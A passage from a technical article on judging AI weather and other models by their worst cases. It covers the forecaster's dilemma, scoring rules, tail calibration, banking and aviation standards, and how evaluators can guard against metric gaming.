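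The overall RMSE could hide this because records are so rare. The test covered 244,450 locations twice a day, or about 179 million cases, and only one case in 1,100 was a heat record. If a model had an RMSE of 1 degree on ordinary cases and 3 degrees on heat records, its overall RMSE would be 1.004 degrees.

The AI models' forecasts were also generally too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold, and the errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES's errors were much less one-sided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data, whereas physical equations still apply beyond those values. They want weather services to keep running both AI and physics-based models.

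### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the cases in which an extreme occurred ignores every false alarm. Suppose a town's record high is 38 degrees, and that 10 of the next 100 days will reach 40 degrees while the rest reach 30. One forecaster knows only these frequencies and forecasts the mean, 31 degrees, every day. A second forecaster has some skill and can identify 20 risky days, on which the chance of 40 degrees is 40%. She forecasts the mean for those days, 34 degrees. On the other 80 days the chance is 2.5%, so she forecasts 30.25 degrees. An alarmist forecasts 40 degrees every day.

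| Forecaster | RMSE on all 100 days | RMSE on the 10 record days |
|---|---|---|
| Always 31 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Skilled | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Always 40 | 9.5 | 0 |

If people judge forecasters only by the disasters that happened, forecasters have an incentive to predict disasters all the time. An alarmist who does this can know nothing about any particular day and still get a perfect score on the record days. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the name of this problem, the forecaster's dilemma, to a 2017 article by Lerch and colleagues.

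Selecting extreme outcomes also makes good forecasts look too timid. *Beyond the record* gives a short proof. Let $\mu$ be the ideal mean forecast for an uncertain temperature $Z$, so that the average of $\mu-Z$ over all possible outcomes is zero. If an evaluator keeps only the outcomes above a threshold $u$, the average of the remaining outcomes is higher than $\mu$, and therefore

$$E[\mu-Z\mid Z>u]=\mu-E[Z\mid Z>u]<0.$$

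Raising $u$ removes the mildest of the remaining outcomes, so the shortfall grows or stays the same. If the temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 2, the ideal forecast is on average 3.1 degrees too low on days above 37, 4.7 too low on days above 39 and 6.6 too low on days above 41. Zhang and colleagues attribute the same pattern of growing error to a soft cap, but the forecast in this example has no cap.

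The proof doesn't explain why HRES fell short by less than the AI models. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop. If it were a random draw from the possible outcomes, its average would also be $\mu$, and selecting hot days would make it fall short by as much as the AI models. But HRES was evidently not just a random draw. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* reports that in 2022, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's lower-resolution simulations in over 80% of heat records, when a random draw would be warmer about half the time. HRES may have used better information about those days, tended to forecast more heat in general, or benefited from the data used to judge it.

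Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and made two checks that go beyond errors on observed records. One used precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that a model forecast. They shifted each model's forecasts up and down by varying amounts to see how many false alarms it would raise for a given share of records caught. A model that forecast records indiscriminately would do badly on this check. HRES had higher precision at the same recall for all three kinds of record.

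For the other check, they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, using only those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES again had the lower RMSE. This evidence is weaker because it covers one AI model and far fewer cases. It also leaves out every false alarm that HRES raised alone, which is where HRES is weakest.

### Scores that count false alarms

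Biegert and colleagues, one of whom was first author on the 2020 comparison, scored HRES and three AI models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and the newer Aurora) on the same data from 2022. They used 708 start times and lead times from one to ten days, and defined records as Zhang and colleagues had.

The outcome-weighted MSE is the score that causes the dilemma. Let $x_i$ be the forecast, $y_i$ the outcome and $t_i$ the existing record. For heat or wind, let $r_i$ be 1 if the outcome exceeds the record and 0 if it doesn't. Then

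$$\text{outcome-weighted MSE}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,(x_i-y_i)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n r_i}.$$

For a fixed threshold $t$, the best forecast under this score is $E[Y\mid Y>t]$, the mean of the outcomes that break the record. A forecaster therefore scores best by assuming that a record is certain, as the alarmist does.

The threshold-weighted MSE averages over all cases but counts only the part of each squared error that belongs to the region beyond the record. Measure the forecast and the outcome from the record, so that $a=x-t$ and $b=y-t$. The penalty for one case is then:

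| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | record | record | $(a-b)^2$ |
| Miss | no record | record | $b^2$ |
| False alarm | record | no record | $a^2-2ab$ |
| Correct forecast of no record | no record | no record | 0 |

Suppose the record is 38 degrees. If the forecast is 36 and the temperature reaches 40, the forecast is a miss, with $a=-2$ and $b=2$, and its penalty is 4. If the forecast is 40 and the temperature reaches only 36, the forecast is a false alarm, and its penalty is 4 + 8 = 12. Both have a squared error of 16, but the false alarm's penalty is three times as large. The remaining 12 points for the miss and 4 for the false alarm go to a companion score for temperatures below the record. The ratio of three holds whenever the forecast and outcome are equally far from the record on opposite sides. Biegert and colleagues think the score penalizes false alarms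 more because it still rewards forecasting the mean, which seldom lies beyond a record.

In the 100-day example, this score is bad for the alarmist, at 32.4. But the skilled forecaster and the one who always forecasts 31 both get 0.4. Neither ever forecasts a temperature above 38, so all their forecasts count as "no record" and the score doesn't reflect their difference in skill.

The choice between the two scores reversed the ranking of real models. On the outcome-weighted MSE, HRES was generally the best for heat, cold and wind at every lead time, in line with the 2020 results, and Pangu-Weather was generally the worst. On the threshold-weighted MSE, Aurora was generally the best for all three, while HRES often did worse than even Pangu-Weather and was considerably worse than every AI model at longer lead times. On the ordinary MSE over all cases, HRES was slightly ahead at a lead time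 of one day, and Aurora had the most accurate temperature forecasts beyond one day.

Miss rates and false alarm ratios explain the reversal. The miss rate is the share of actual records that the model failed to forecast, and the false alarm ratio is the share of the records it forecast that didn't happen.

| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms | Cold: missed | Cold: false alarms | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms |
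|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |

HRES missed the fewest records of every kind, but nearly two-thirds of the heat records it forecast never happened. It forecast 52% more heat records than occurred, while Aurora forecast 62% fewer. False alarms made up 65% to 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted MSE, but the outcome-weighted MSE excludes them.

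To choose between these models, a user must decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. For every 100 heat records, the rates in the table imply that HRES caught 53 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora caught 27 and raised 11. HRES is therefore the better choice if missing a record is more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm. For cold and wind, the break-even ratio is about two. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply would probably prefer HRES for heat. The threshold-weighted MSE builds in nearly the opposite preference, though Biegert and colleagues warn against reading its factor of three as a measure of harm.

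Users can also adjust a forecast before acting on it. Someone who knows that Aurora understates extremes could issue a warning whenever its forecast comes within a degree of the record. To separate the information in a forecast from the errors that such adjustments could correct, Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted MSE into parts. One part, discrimination, measures how well the forecasts distinguish more extreme outcomes from milder ones. Another, miscalibration, measures how much the score would improve if someone replaced each forecast with the value it usually implies. The four models had similar discrimination, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and most of the differences in score came from miscalibration.

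They also converted each model's forecasts into probabilities, using the conversion that best fitted the test data, and scored those probabilities. HRES no longer had a consistent lead. Aurora was best for heat ten days ahead, and both Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES on cold records at medium and long lead times. These scores estimate what an ideal correction could achieve. A weather service would gain less because it would have to work out its correction from earlier years.

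Each of these scores favours certain models. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome-weighted MSE favours models that forecast too many extremes, and that the threshold-weighted MSE arguably favours AI models trained to minimise squared error. They leave open whether a suitable score exists for single-number forecasts.

### Forecasts that state probabilities

Part of the difficulty is that an AI model trained on squared error forecasts a mean, whereas HRES gives one way the weather could turn out. An ensemble avoids this problem by producing many possible outcomes, called members. If 15 of 50 members exceed a record, the forecast chance of a new record is 30%, even if the average of all 50 is well below the record.

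*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It covers heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above all 50 physics-based forecasts, even those made 12 hours earlier. WeatherGen gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

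These percentages come only from days that broke a record, so they have the same weakness as the outcome-weighted MSE. An ensemble with a wide enough range would never miss a record. The researchers also tested a standard statistical correction that uses past errors to adjust the physics-based ensemble's average and spread. After the correction, all the members missed a record together only 9% to 16% of the time, about as often as in the AI ensembles, but the corrected ensemble forecast too many records.

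The Brier score is better evidence because it also counts false alarms. It is the MSE of the stated probabilities, so a forecaster does best by stating the true chance of a record. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, WeatherGen's was 21% better, and the corrected ensemble's was 14% better. The corrected ensemble's forecasts were therefore still worse overall than the AI models', even though the correction had closed the gap in misses.

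*Beyond the record* tested four AI ensembles on a coarser grid, again for 2022, and included cold and wind. Its main score is a threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole forecast distribution with the outcome. To calculate it for heat, evaluators replace every value below the record with the record, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then compute the ordinary CRPS. All four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days. For wind, three of the four did, while GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, scored 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead.

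The researchers then raised the threshold beyond the record, in steps based on how much each location's monthly extremes vary from year to year. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' advantage on heat grew from 18–34% at the record to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. If their forecasts were capped near the training data, this advantage would be expected to shrink. But such heat occurred in only 28 cases, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also forecast such heat about eight times as often as it happened, which made it easy to beat. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for winds this extreme was 21% worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

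WeatherNext 2 improved the threshold-weighted score for heat records by 21% two days ahead, but about 99% of that improvement came from cases in which no record occurred. Giving a low probability to a record that doesn't happen is a real skill, because people stop listening to a service that raises too many false alarms, but it is a different skill from forecasting a disaster. In the cases where a record did occur, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. The other three AI ensembles improved on both kinds of case.

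### Which data count as the truth

Because no instrument measures the temperature at every point on a global grid, researchers usually check forecasts against ERA5 or against HRES-fc0, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. Both combine observations with a physics-based model, and they often disagree about extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* reports that in 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records over land and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

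*Beyond the record* shows how much this can matter with the single-number forecasts for 2020. The researchers selected records using ERA5, then measured the errors of the same forecasts on those cases against each dataset. The table gives the RMSE of the forecasts made two days ahead.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES-fc0 (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
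|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

On heat records, HRES is the worst of the four models when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against HRES-fc0. The same reversal occurs on cold records and in temperature RMSE over all cases, so the problem isn't confined to extremes. For wind, HRES has the lowest error on observed records against both datasets.

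Zhang and colleagues followed the common practice of judging each model against its own data, ERA5 for the AI models and HRES-fc0 for HRES. On that basis, the table's heat figures are 0.87 for HRES and 1.42 to 1.48 for the AI models, which agrees with their conclusion. But they selected the records using ERA5, and they note that HRES-fc0 was slightly less extreme than ERA5 on the heat and cold records, so HRES had a slightly easier target.

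They repeated the comparison using HRES-fc0 for every model, with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather meant for operational use, and HRES won again. GraphCast had an advantage in that test because its developers had adjusted it using HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. HRES also had an advantage, because the data used as the truth came from its own starting point.

Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both datasets incorporate their readings. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* used 5,778 stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at three days and 19% better at three and a half. The physics-based ensemble had scored better at three days when measured against ERA5. The station results favor the AI ensembles, but by less than the 24% measured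 against HRES-fc0. About half of the station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, while 62–63% were above every member of the physics-based ensemble.

The studies leave little doubt that HRES and the AI models behaved differently in a way the overall RMSE didn't show. In the 2020 forecasts two days ahead, *Beyond the record* counted 4,438 wind records forecast by HRES and between 1,096 and 1,344 by each AI model. For heat, the counts were 5,489 for HRES and between 3,888 and 4,728 for each AI model. These counts don't depend on which data an evaluator treats as the truth. GraphCast and FuXi forecast less than a third as many record winds as HRES, even though their wind RMSE against ERA5 was better.

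Whether AI or physics-based models are better at extremes is still in dispute. The evidence for HRES is strongest on the intensity of record winds, where its error on observed records remained lower when the data changed. The evidence for AI ensembles is strongest on the probability of record heat, where they beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against both HRES-fc0 and weather stations. These results don't contradict each other, since they concern different weather, kinds of forecast and AI models. None of the four comparisons directly tested storms or heavy rain. All of them used weather from 2018 to 2022, and newer systems such as WeatherNext 3 may perform differently.

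### What an average penalty cannot detect

The trouble with the outcome-weighted MSE is that it isn't a consistent scoring function for the mean. A scoring function $S(x,y)$ is consistent for a property $T$ of a distribution, such as its mean or median, if stating the true value of that property always gives the lowest expected penalty:

$$E[S(T(F),Y)]\le E[S(x,Y)]\quad\text{for every forecast }x\text{, when }Y\text{ follows }F.$$

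A consistent scoring function is strictly consistent if no other forecast does equally well. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean. The threshold-weighted MSE is consistent for the mean but not strictly consistent, which is why two forecasters of unequal skill could both score 0.4.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no scoring function is strictly consistent for the worst that can happen, meaning that none always gives the correct answer a lower expected penalty than every other answer. Suppose evaluators ask for the highest temperature that a place can reach, which is 45 degrees under distribution $G$ and 60 under distribution $F$. If the temperature comes from $F$ with a small probability $\lambda$ and from $G$ otherwise, the correct answer is 60 however small $\lambda$ is, because 60 is possible. But the expected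 penalty is an average, so it changes gradually with $\lambda$. If answering 45 has a lower expected penalty than answering 60 when $\lambda$ is zero, it still does when $\lambda$ is tiny, even though 45 is then wrong.

Asking for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem. The counterpart of a consistent scoring function is then a proper scoring rule, under which stating the true distribution gives the lowest expected penalty. The Brier score and the CRPS are examples. Let $\bar S(A,B)$ be the expected penalty for forecasting distribution $A$ when the outcomes follow $B$. If the truth is $G$ and someone forecasts the mixture $F_\lambda$, Brehmer and Strokorb show that

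$$\bar S(F_\lambda,G)-\bar S(G,G)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left[\bar S(G,F)-\bar S(F,F)\right].$$

If the quantity in square brackets is 10 and $\lambda$ is one in a million, the forecaster who wrongly believes that 60 degrees is possible loses at most 0.00001 points on average. A smaller $\lambda$ can bring the average scores as close together as we like, while the stated maximum stays 15 degrees too high. A forecast can also get the heaviness of the tail wrong with an equally small effect on its score, because a mixture's tail is as heavy as the heavier of its two components' tails, however small that component's share.

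This is a much more general form of the dilution that affects RMSE. It applies to every proper scoring rule with finite expected values, including versions that give extra weight to extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that using a whole class of scoring rules together doesn't avoid it either.

The theorem concerns the very end of the tail, which people rarely need to know exactly. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that a high quantile or an expected shortfall is less extreme and easier to score. A quantile has a strictly consistent scoring function, and expected shortfall has one if the forecaster also states the matching quantile. The theorem shows only that some pairs of forecasts with very different tails have nearly equal scores. The Brier scores for record heat still have value, because they measure how well a model predicts whether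 the temperature will pass a fixed threshold. But evaluators can't conclude from an excellent average score that a model is right about events far beyond that threshold.

### Tail calibration

Another approach is to check the forecast probabilities of extremes directly against what happened. Allen and colleagues call a forecast tail calibrated if it meets two conditions as the threshold $t$ rises towards the highest possible outcome. The first concerns how often extremes occur. If $F(t)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $t$, then

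$$\frac{P(Y>t)}{E[1-F(t)]}\to 1.$$

To test the forecasts, evaluators add up the forecast probabilities of a record and compare the total with the number of records that occurred. If the probabilities add up to 100, about 100 records should have occurred.

The other condition concerns severity. Each forecast implies a distribution for how far the outcome will pass the threshold, if it does. Half of the actual margins should be larger than the forecast's median margin, a tenth should be above its 90th percentile, and so on.

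A forecast can meet one condition and fail the other. If a forecaster doubles the true probability of every temperature above 38 degrees, the margins will be right but half as many records will occur as forecast. Another forecaster may predict the right number of records but expect them all to be narrow, and so be unprepared for a heatwave that breaks the record by five degrees.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* applied both conditions to the heat forecasts for 2022, with HRES-fc0 as the truth. These are the results for records three days ahead:

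| Ensemble | Records that occurred for every 100 forecast |
|---|---|
| Physics-based | 148 |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 72 |
| WeatherGen | about 95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | about 97 |

The AI ensembles did well on severity too. The share of margins up to any given point in the forecast distribution was within two percentage points of the ideal. From these figures, but not from a ranking, a user of the physics-based ensemble can learn that its probabilities of record heat are too low, and roughly by how much.

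A forecast can have good tail calibration without being useful. Someone who stated the long-run chance of a record every day, without looking at the weather, would pass both checks but never give a specific warning. A forecaster can also pass because opposite errors cancel out. Allen and colleagues describe one whose probabilities of extreme outcomes are, at random, either 50% too high or 50% too low, so they are right on average although each one is wrong. Evaluators therefore also need a score such as the Brier score to measure how well the forecasts distinguish dangerous days from safe ones.

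The definition also describes what happens as the threshold keeps rising, but very high thresholds leave too few real cases to check. On the grid that *Beyond the record* used, ERA5 contained 5,129 cases of record heat over land in 2022. Only four of them exceeded the old record by more than two and a half standard deviations. Evaluators can check calibration at the record itself, but for the most extreme heat they have to assume that the forecasts are as reliable as they are for milder records.

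## The case for replacing RMSE and the case for keeping it

No average score can rule out a rare disaster, yet most results tables still lead with a single average, and for numerical predictions it is usually the RMSE. Someone who wants a tail measure in that place can argue as follows:

1. Whether a system is safe depends on its worst cases.
2. The RMSE does not determine how bad or how common those cases are.
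3. Developers improve whatever the headline number measures.
4. The headline number should therefore measure the tail.

Safety engineers largely accept that safety depends on the worst cases. Rabanser and colleagues found that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries assess how likely a failure is separately from how much harm it would do. US aviation regulators, for example, aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. But small errors can do more harm in total than large ones. Suppose a dosing system kills one patient in a million through a gross error, while its slight, routine errors weaken the treatment enough to kill another ten in a million. A measure of only the largest errors would miss most of the deaths.

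Models A and B prove that RMSE doesn't determine the worst cases, but they don't show how often this changes a decision. Ranking eight glucose models by RMSE gave almost the same order as ranking them by risky predictions, but two interatomic potentials with the same RMSE differed fivefold in their rate of large force errors. Evaluators can't tell which situation they are in without calculating a tail measure, which is a good reason to calculate one every time.

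There is also good evidence that developers adapt to the scores used to judge them. Gneiting simulated a forecaster who knows the scoring function in advance and gives whatever forecast will score best. One of the scores was the absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the true value. A forecast of almost zero is never more than 100% off, but a sensible forecast can be off by millions of percent when the true value is close to zero. The forecaster therefore predicted 0.0000000001 every day and had an average score of 1.00, while a statistician who forecast the true mean scored about 258,000.

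The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that there can be only one headline number and that the test contains enough failures to estimate the tail, and neither is generally true. An evaluator can set a limit on the tail, as the FDA does for glucose monitors, and use RMSE to choose among the systems that pass. Liu and colleagues likewise base the choice of metrics on the task, the data and the consequences of errors, and separate the metrics that evaluators should use to decide from those that only help with diagnosis.

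### What RMSE does better

RMSE uses every case, so it is more precise than a tail measure when errors don't have heavy tails. If errors are normally distributed around zero, estimating the RMSE with a standard error of 1% takes about 5,000 cases. The same precision for expected shortfall over the worst 1% takes about 22,000. RMSE loses this advantage when errors have heavy tails, but then the tail measures are imprecise too.

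Squared error is also easier to minimise. Its slope is proportional to the error, so every case in a training batch contributes to the model's adjustment. In a batch of 1,000 cases, expected shortfall over the worst 1% uses only ten, and the maximum error uses one. This supports training on squared error more than reporting it, since developers can train on one measure and report another.

A stronger reason to keep reporting RMSE is that it allows comparison with earlier work. In Gneiting's survey of 208 forecasting papers published in twelve journals in 2008, 177 used squared error or its root. A weather researcher who stopped reporting RMSE would lose the comparison with decades of results. Businesses would lose less by dropping it, because only 6 to 10% of respondents in three surveys published between 1995 and 2007 used squared error.

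RMSE's most important advantage for safety is that it reveals a broad decline in accuracy, as when an updated glucose model is much less accurate for 99% of patients but slightly more accurate for the rest.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Error for 99% of patients (mg/dL) | 5 | 20 |
| Error for the other 1% (mg/dL) | 60 | 55 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 60 | 55 |
| Maximum error | 60 | 55 |
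| Share of errors above 40 | 1% | 1% |
| RMSE | 7.8 | 20.6 |

All three tail measures are as good or better for the new version, so a developer who watched only those would release it. Yet its errors are four times as large for nearly everyone, and the patients it helps still get forecasts that are badly wrong. Releasing the update would be right if an error of 60 were fatal and one of 55 harmless, but the table doesn't measure harm. Expected shortfall over the worst 5% would also have shown the decline, because it rises from 16 to 27. A developer who wants to avoid RMSE can therefore report expected shortfall at several levels, but one of them has to cover a large share of the cases.

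### What banks changed and what they kept

Banks hold capital against possible trading losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global minimum standards, used to measure those losses with the 99% value at risk. Its current *Internal models approach* requires banks that use their own models to base this capital on expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. They must calculate expected shortfall daily and calibrate it to the worst 12 months for their portfolio since at least 2007, so a few calm years can't make the risk look small.

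The US has been slower, with regulators proposing the change in March 2026. They did so because expected shortfall "better accounts for tail risk", according to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals* (2026). In July, ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, welcomed the wider proposal in its *US Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update* (2026) but asked for changes before a final rule.

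Unlike the 99% value at risk, expected shortfall takes account of the size of losses rarer than 1 in 100. Replacing 99% value at risk with 97.5% expected shortfall hardly changes the result for normally distributed losses, despite the lower percentage. The 99% quantile is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the average of the worst 2.5% of losses is 2.34 above it. Expected shortfall exceeds value at risk by more when the tail is heavier, for example by 11% for a Student's t distribution with $\nu=3$.

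Regulators kept quantiles, however, for backtesting, or comparing a model's past forecasts with what happened. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* has banks count the days on which they lost more than the model's one-day 99% value at risk. A correct model should have about 2.5 such days, called exceptions, in 250 trading days. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, where it must hold more capital, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where it may lose permission to use the model. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the horizon is one day because banks change their positions too much over longer periods for the comparison to be meaningful.

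Even this simple count is weak evidence. If exceptions are independent, about 11% of correct models will land outside the green zone, and a model that has exceptions twice as often as it should will stay inside it 44% of the time. Expected shortfall is even harder to check, because the worst 2.5% of 250 days is about six days, and the test depends on the size of the losses as well as their number.

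### Why forecasts of expected shortfall are hard to compare

There is also a mathematical obstacle, because Gneiting proved that no scoring function is strictly consistent for expected shortfall alone. In statistical terms, expected shortfall is not elicitable.

An example shows why. Suppose evaluators ask for the expected shortfall over the worst 10% of outcomes. Under distribution $F$, the loss is always 10, so the answer is 10. Under $G$, the loss is 20 with a probability of 5% and zero otherwise, so the answer is again 10. Now let a coin toss decide whether the loss comes from $F$ or $G$. The loss is then 20 with a probability of 2.5% and 10 with a probability of 50%, so the worst 10% of outcomes average

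$$\frac{2.5\times20+7.5\times10}{10}=12.5.$$

A strictly consistent scoring function would have to give the answer 10 a lower expected penalty than 12.5 under both $F$ and $G$. The expected penalty under the coin toss is the average of those two, so 10 would also have a lower expected penalty there, although 12.5 is correct. Therefore, no scoring function can be strictly consistent here. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) gives the general condition that mixing two distributions with the same value must leave that value unchanged.

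The solution is to ask for the quantile as well. $F$ and $G$ have different 90% quantiles, 10 and 0, so they no longer have the same correct answer. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that value at risk and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions. Similarly, the variance isn't elicitable alone, but it is when forecasters also state the mean.

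Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of scoring functions for the pair. A simplified version for losses is

$$S(t,s,y)=e^{-s}\left(t+\frac{\max(y-t,0)}{q}-s-1\right),$$

where $t$ is the forecast quantile, $s$ is the forecast shortfall over the worst share $q$, and $y$ is the actual loss. The first two terms in the brackets are Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for a single case. Their average is lowest when $t$ is the true quantile, and that lowest value is the true expected shortfall. The best choice of $s$ is then the same number.

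This result matters for ranking forecasters, but Fissler and colleagues note that elicitability is irrelevant to checking whether one model is correct, so regulators could still backtest expected shortfall. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) backtests it indirectly by testing several quantiles at once.

But a correct risk model may still be worse than an available alternative. In simulations of 250 trading days, Fissler and colleagues compared a model that used current information with one based only on the long-run distribution of returns. The less informed model could pass ordinary backtests. Fissler and colleagues suggest requiring banks to show that their model outperforms a standard one.

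The obstacle applies when a developer forecasts the expected shortfall in deployment and someone wants to compare that forecast with a rival's. It doesn't affect an evaluator who sorts the errors of a finished test and averages the worst 1%. Model A's expected shortfall of 1.49 summarizes errors that have already happened, so anyone with the data can check it by arithmetic.

Banking rules also keep measures based on every day's results, alongside a tail measure for capital and a count of exceptions. The Basel Committee requires each trading desk to compare the daily profits and losses implied by its risk model with those from its full valuation of the same positions. A desk is in the green zone only if, over 250 days, the two sets have a rank correlation above 0.80 and similar distributions. If the correlation is below 0.70, the desk can't use its model to set capital, however few exceptions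 it had.

### Accuracy and integrity in aircraft navigation

Aviation regulators never had to choose a single measure for satellite navigation, because they set separate requirements for ordinary and dangerous errors. The standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization include these limits for LPV-200, a type of approach in which satellites guide an aircraft down to about 200 feet above the ground:

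| Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy without a fault | Vertical error within 4 metres 95% of the time |
| Rare errors without a fault | Above 10 metres with a probability of at most 1 in 10 million |
| Errors during a fault | Above 15 metres with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 |
| Integrity | Risk of at most 2 in 10 million per approach |

An integrity failure is a dangerous error that nobody detects in time. SatSleuth's *Primary Civil Aviation Concerns with GPS* says integrity is meant to catch signal failures that would otherwise give a pilot or autopilot hazardously misleading information. A large error with a prompt warning doesn't count as an integrity failure, because the crew can abandon the approach. SatSleuth's *Typical Range of Integrity Parameters* lists 6 to 30 seconds as the usual time allowed for an alarm.

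The accuracy limit can't replace the others, even if errors are normally distributed. If a system only just met it, its errors would have a standard deviation of 2.04 metres and would exceed 10 metres about one time in a million, ten times the permitted rate. With heavier tails, the rate would be much higher.

A manufacturer might try to satisfy a rule against undetected errors by building a system that warns all the time, like the alarmist in the forecaster's dilemma. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, therefore limits false alerts as well as setting limits on accuracy and hazardously misleading information. AI agents could have similar requirements, since an agent that asks before deleting a database can avoid a disaster, but one that asks before every step is useless.

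AI developers would find it harder to prove that they meet such limits. By the rule of three, testing alone would take 15 million approaches without a failure to support an integrity risk of 2 in 10 million. Navigation engineers can rely partly on analysis instead, because they know many of the ways a satellite or ground station can fail and can estimate the probability of each. Nobody has a comparable list for a neural network. The Philippine regulator, CAAP (2023), also notes that the navigation signal requirements assume a receiver with no failures that affect integrity, so a passenger's total risk depends on the equipment in the aircraft as well.

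### When the tail measure becomes the target

If a tail measure decides which systems get released, developers will have an incentive to improve the number without improving safety. RMSE has the same problem, but a tail measure depends on fewer cases, so each decision about how to treat a case affects it more. Leaving out Model A's one failure lowers its RMSE from 1.118 to 1.000, but lowers its expected shortfall over the worst 0.1% from 5.9 to 1.0.

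The threshold can be chosen to make a system look safer than it is. If only errors above 10 count, a system that makes thousands of errors of 9.9 passes. The level of expected shortfall can be chosen the same way, since Model A looks safer than Model B over the worst 5% of cases but more dangerous over the worst 1%. Evaluators can reduce the temptation by basing the threshold on the harm they want to prevent and by also reporting results at a lower threshold.

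Developers can also improve a score by choosing the test cases. If they add 90,000 easy cases without a failure to Model A's test, its expected shortfall over the worst 1% falls from 1.49 to 1.05. The number of failures stays at one, so evaluators should publish the count as well as the rate. Leaving out difficult cases can also improve the score. Rabanser and colleagues had good reason to drop the airline tasks that contained mistakes, and this improved the safety results of almost every agent. A company could drop tasks for worse reasons and report a similar improvement.

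Banks have comparable freedom: they design their own models and, beyond a required minimum, may leave out sources of risk unless their supervisor objects. The Basel Committee limits abuse of this freedom in ways that AI evaluators could copy. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't avoid an exception by losing the day's records. Banks must also document and explain every exception. Evaluators of software agents could similarly count a crashed or unrecorded run as a failure until someone shows that it was harmless.

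Severity labels are the easiest part to manipulate because they involve judgment. If an agent commits one high-severity violation in 1,000 tasks, relabelling it as medium removes the only evidence of a catastrophe. It is better for someone outside the developer to assign the labels, and for the developer to release the records of the worst cases so that others can dispute the labels.

Honest developers can also mislead themselves. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of Model A, all equally dangerous, and tests each on 10,000 fresh cases. About seven will show no failures. If the team releases one of those because its tail looks best, it has selected for luck. Retesting the chosen version on cases not used in the selection would give a fair estimate of its failure rate.

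### A model report

A short report can combine the RMSE with the information about the tail. This one uses invented figures for an imaginary model that forecasts blood glucose 30 minutes ahead.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of tests | 20,000 forecasts, one for each of 20,000 patients |
| Source of tests | Adults with type 1 diabetes who use insulin pumps, at random times during ordinary use; no data from these patients in training |
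| Excluded cases | 31, because the sensor had failed before the forecast; records published |
| RMSE | 20.0 mg/dL |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 84 mg/dL |
| Missed severe lows (true level below 54, forecast above 100) | 4; 95% interval for the rate from 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| Lows mistaken for highs (true level below 70, forecast above 180) | 0; 95% upper limit of 1 in 6,700 |
| Worst cases | Three missed lows followed exercise that the patient had not recorded; in the fourth, the sensor had slipped. The largest error was 171 mg/dL, after an unrecorded meal |

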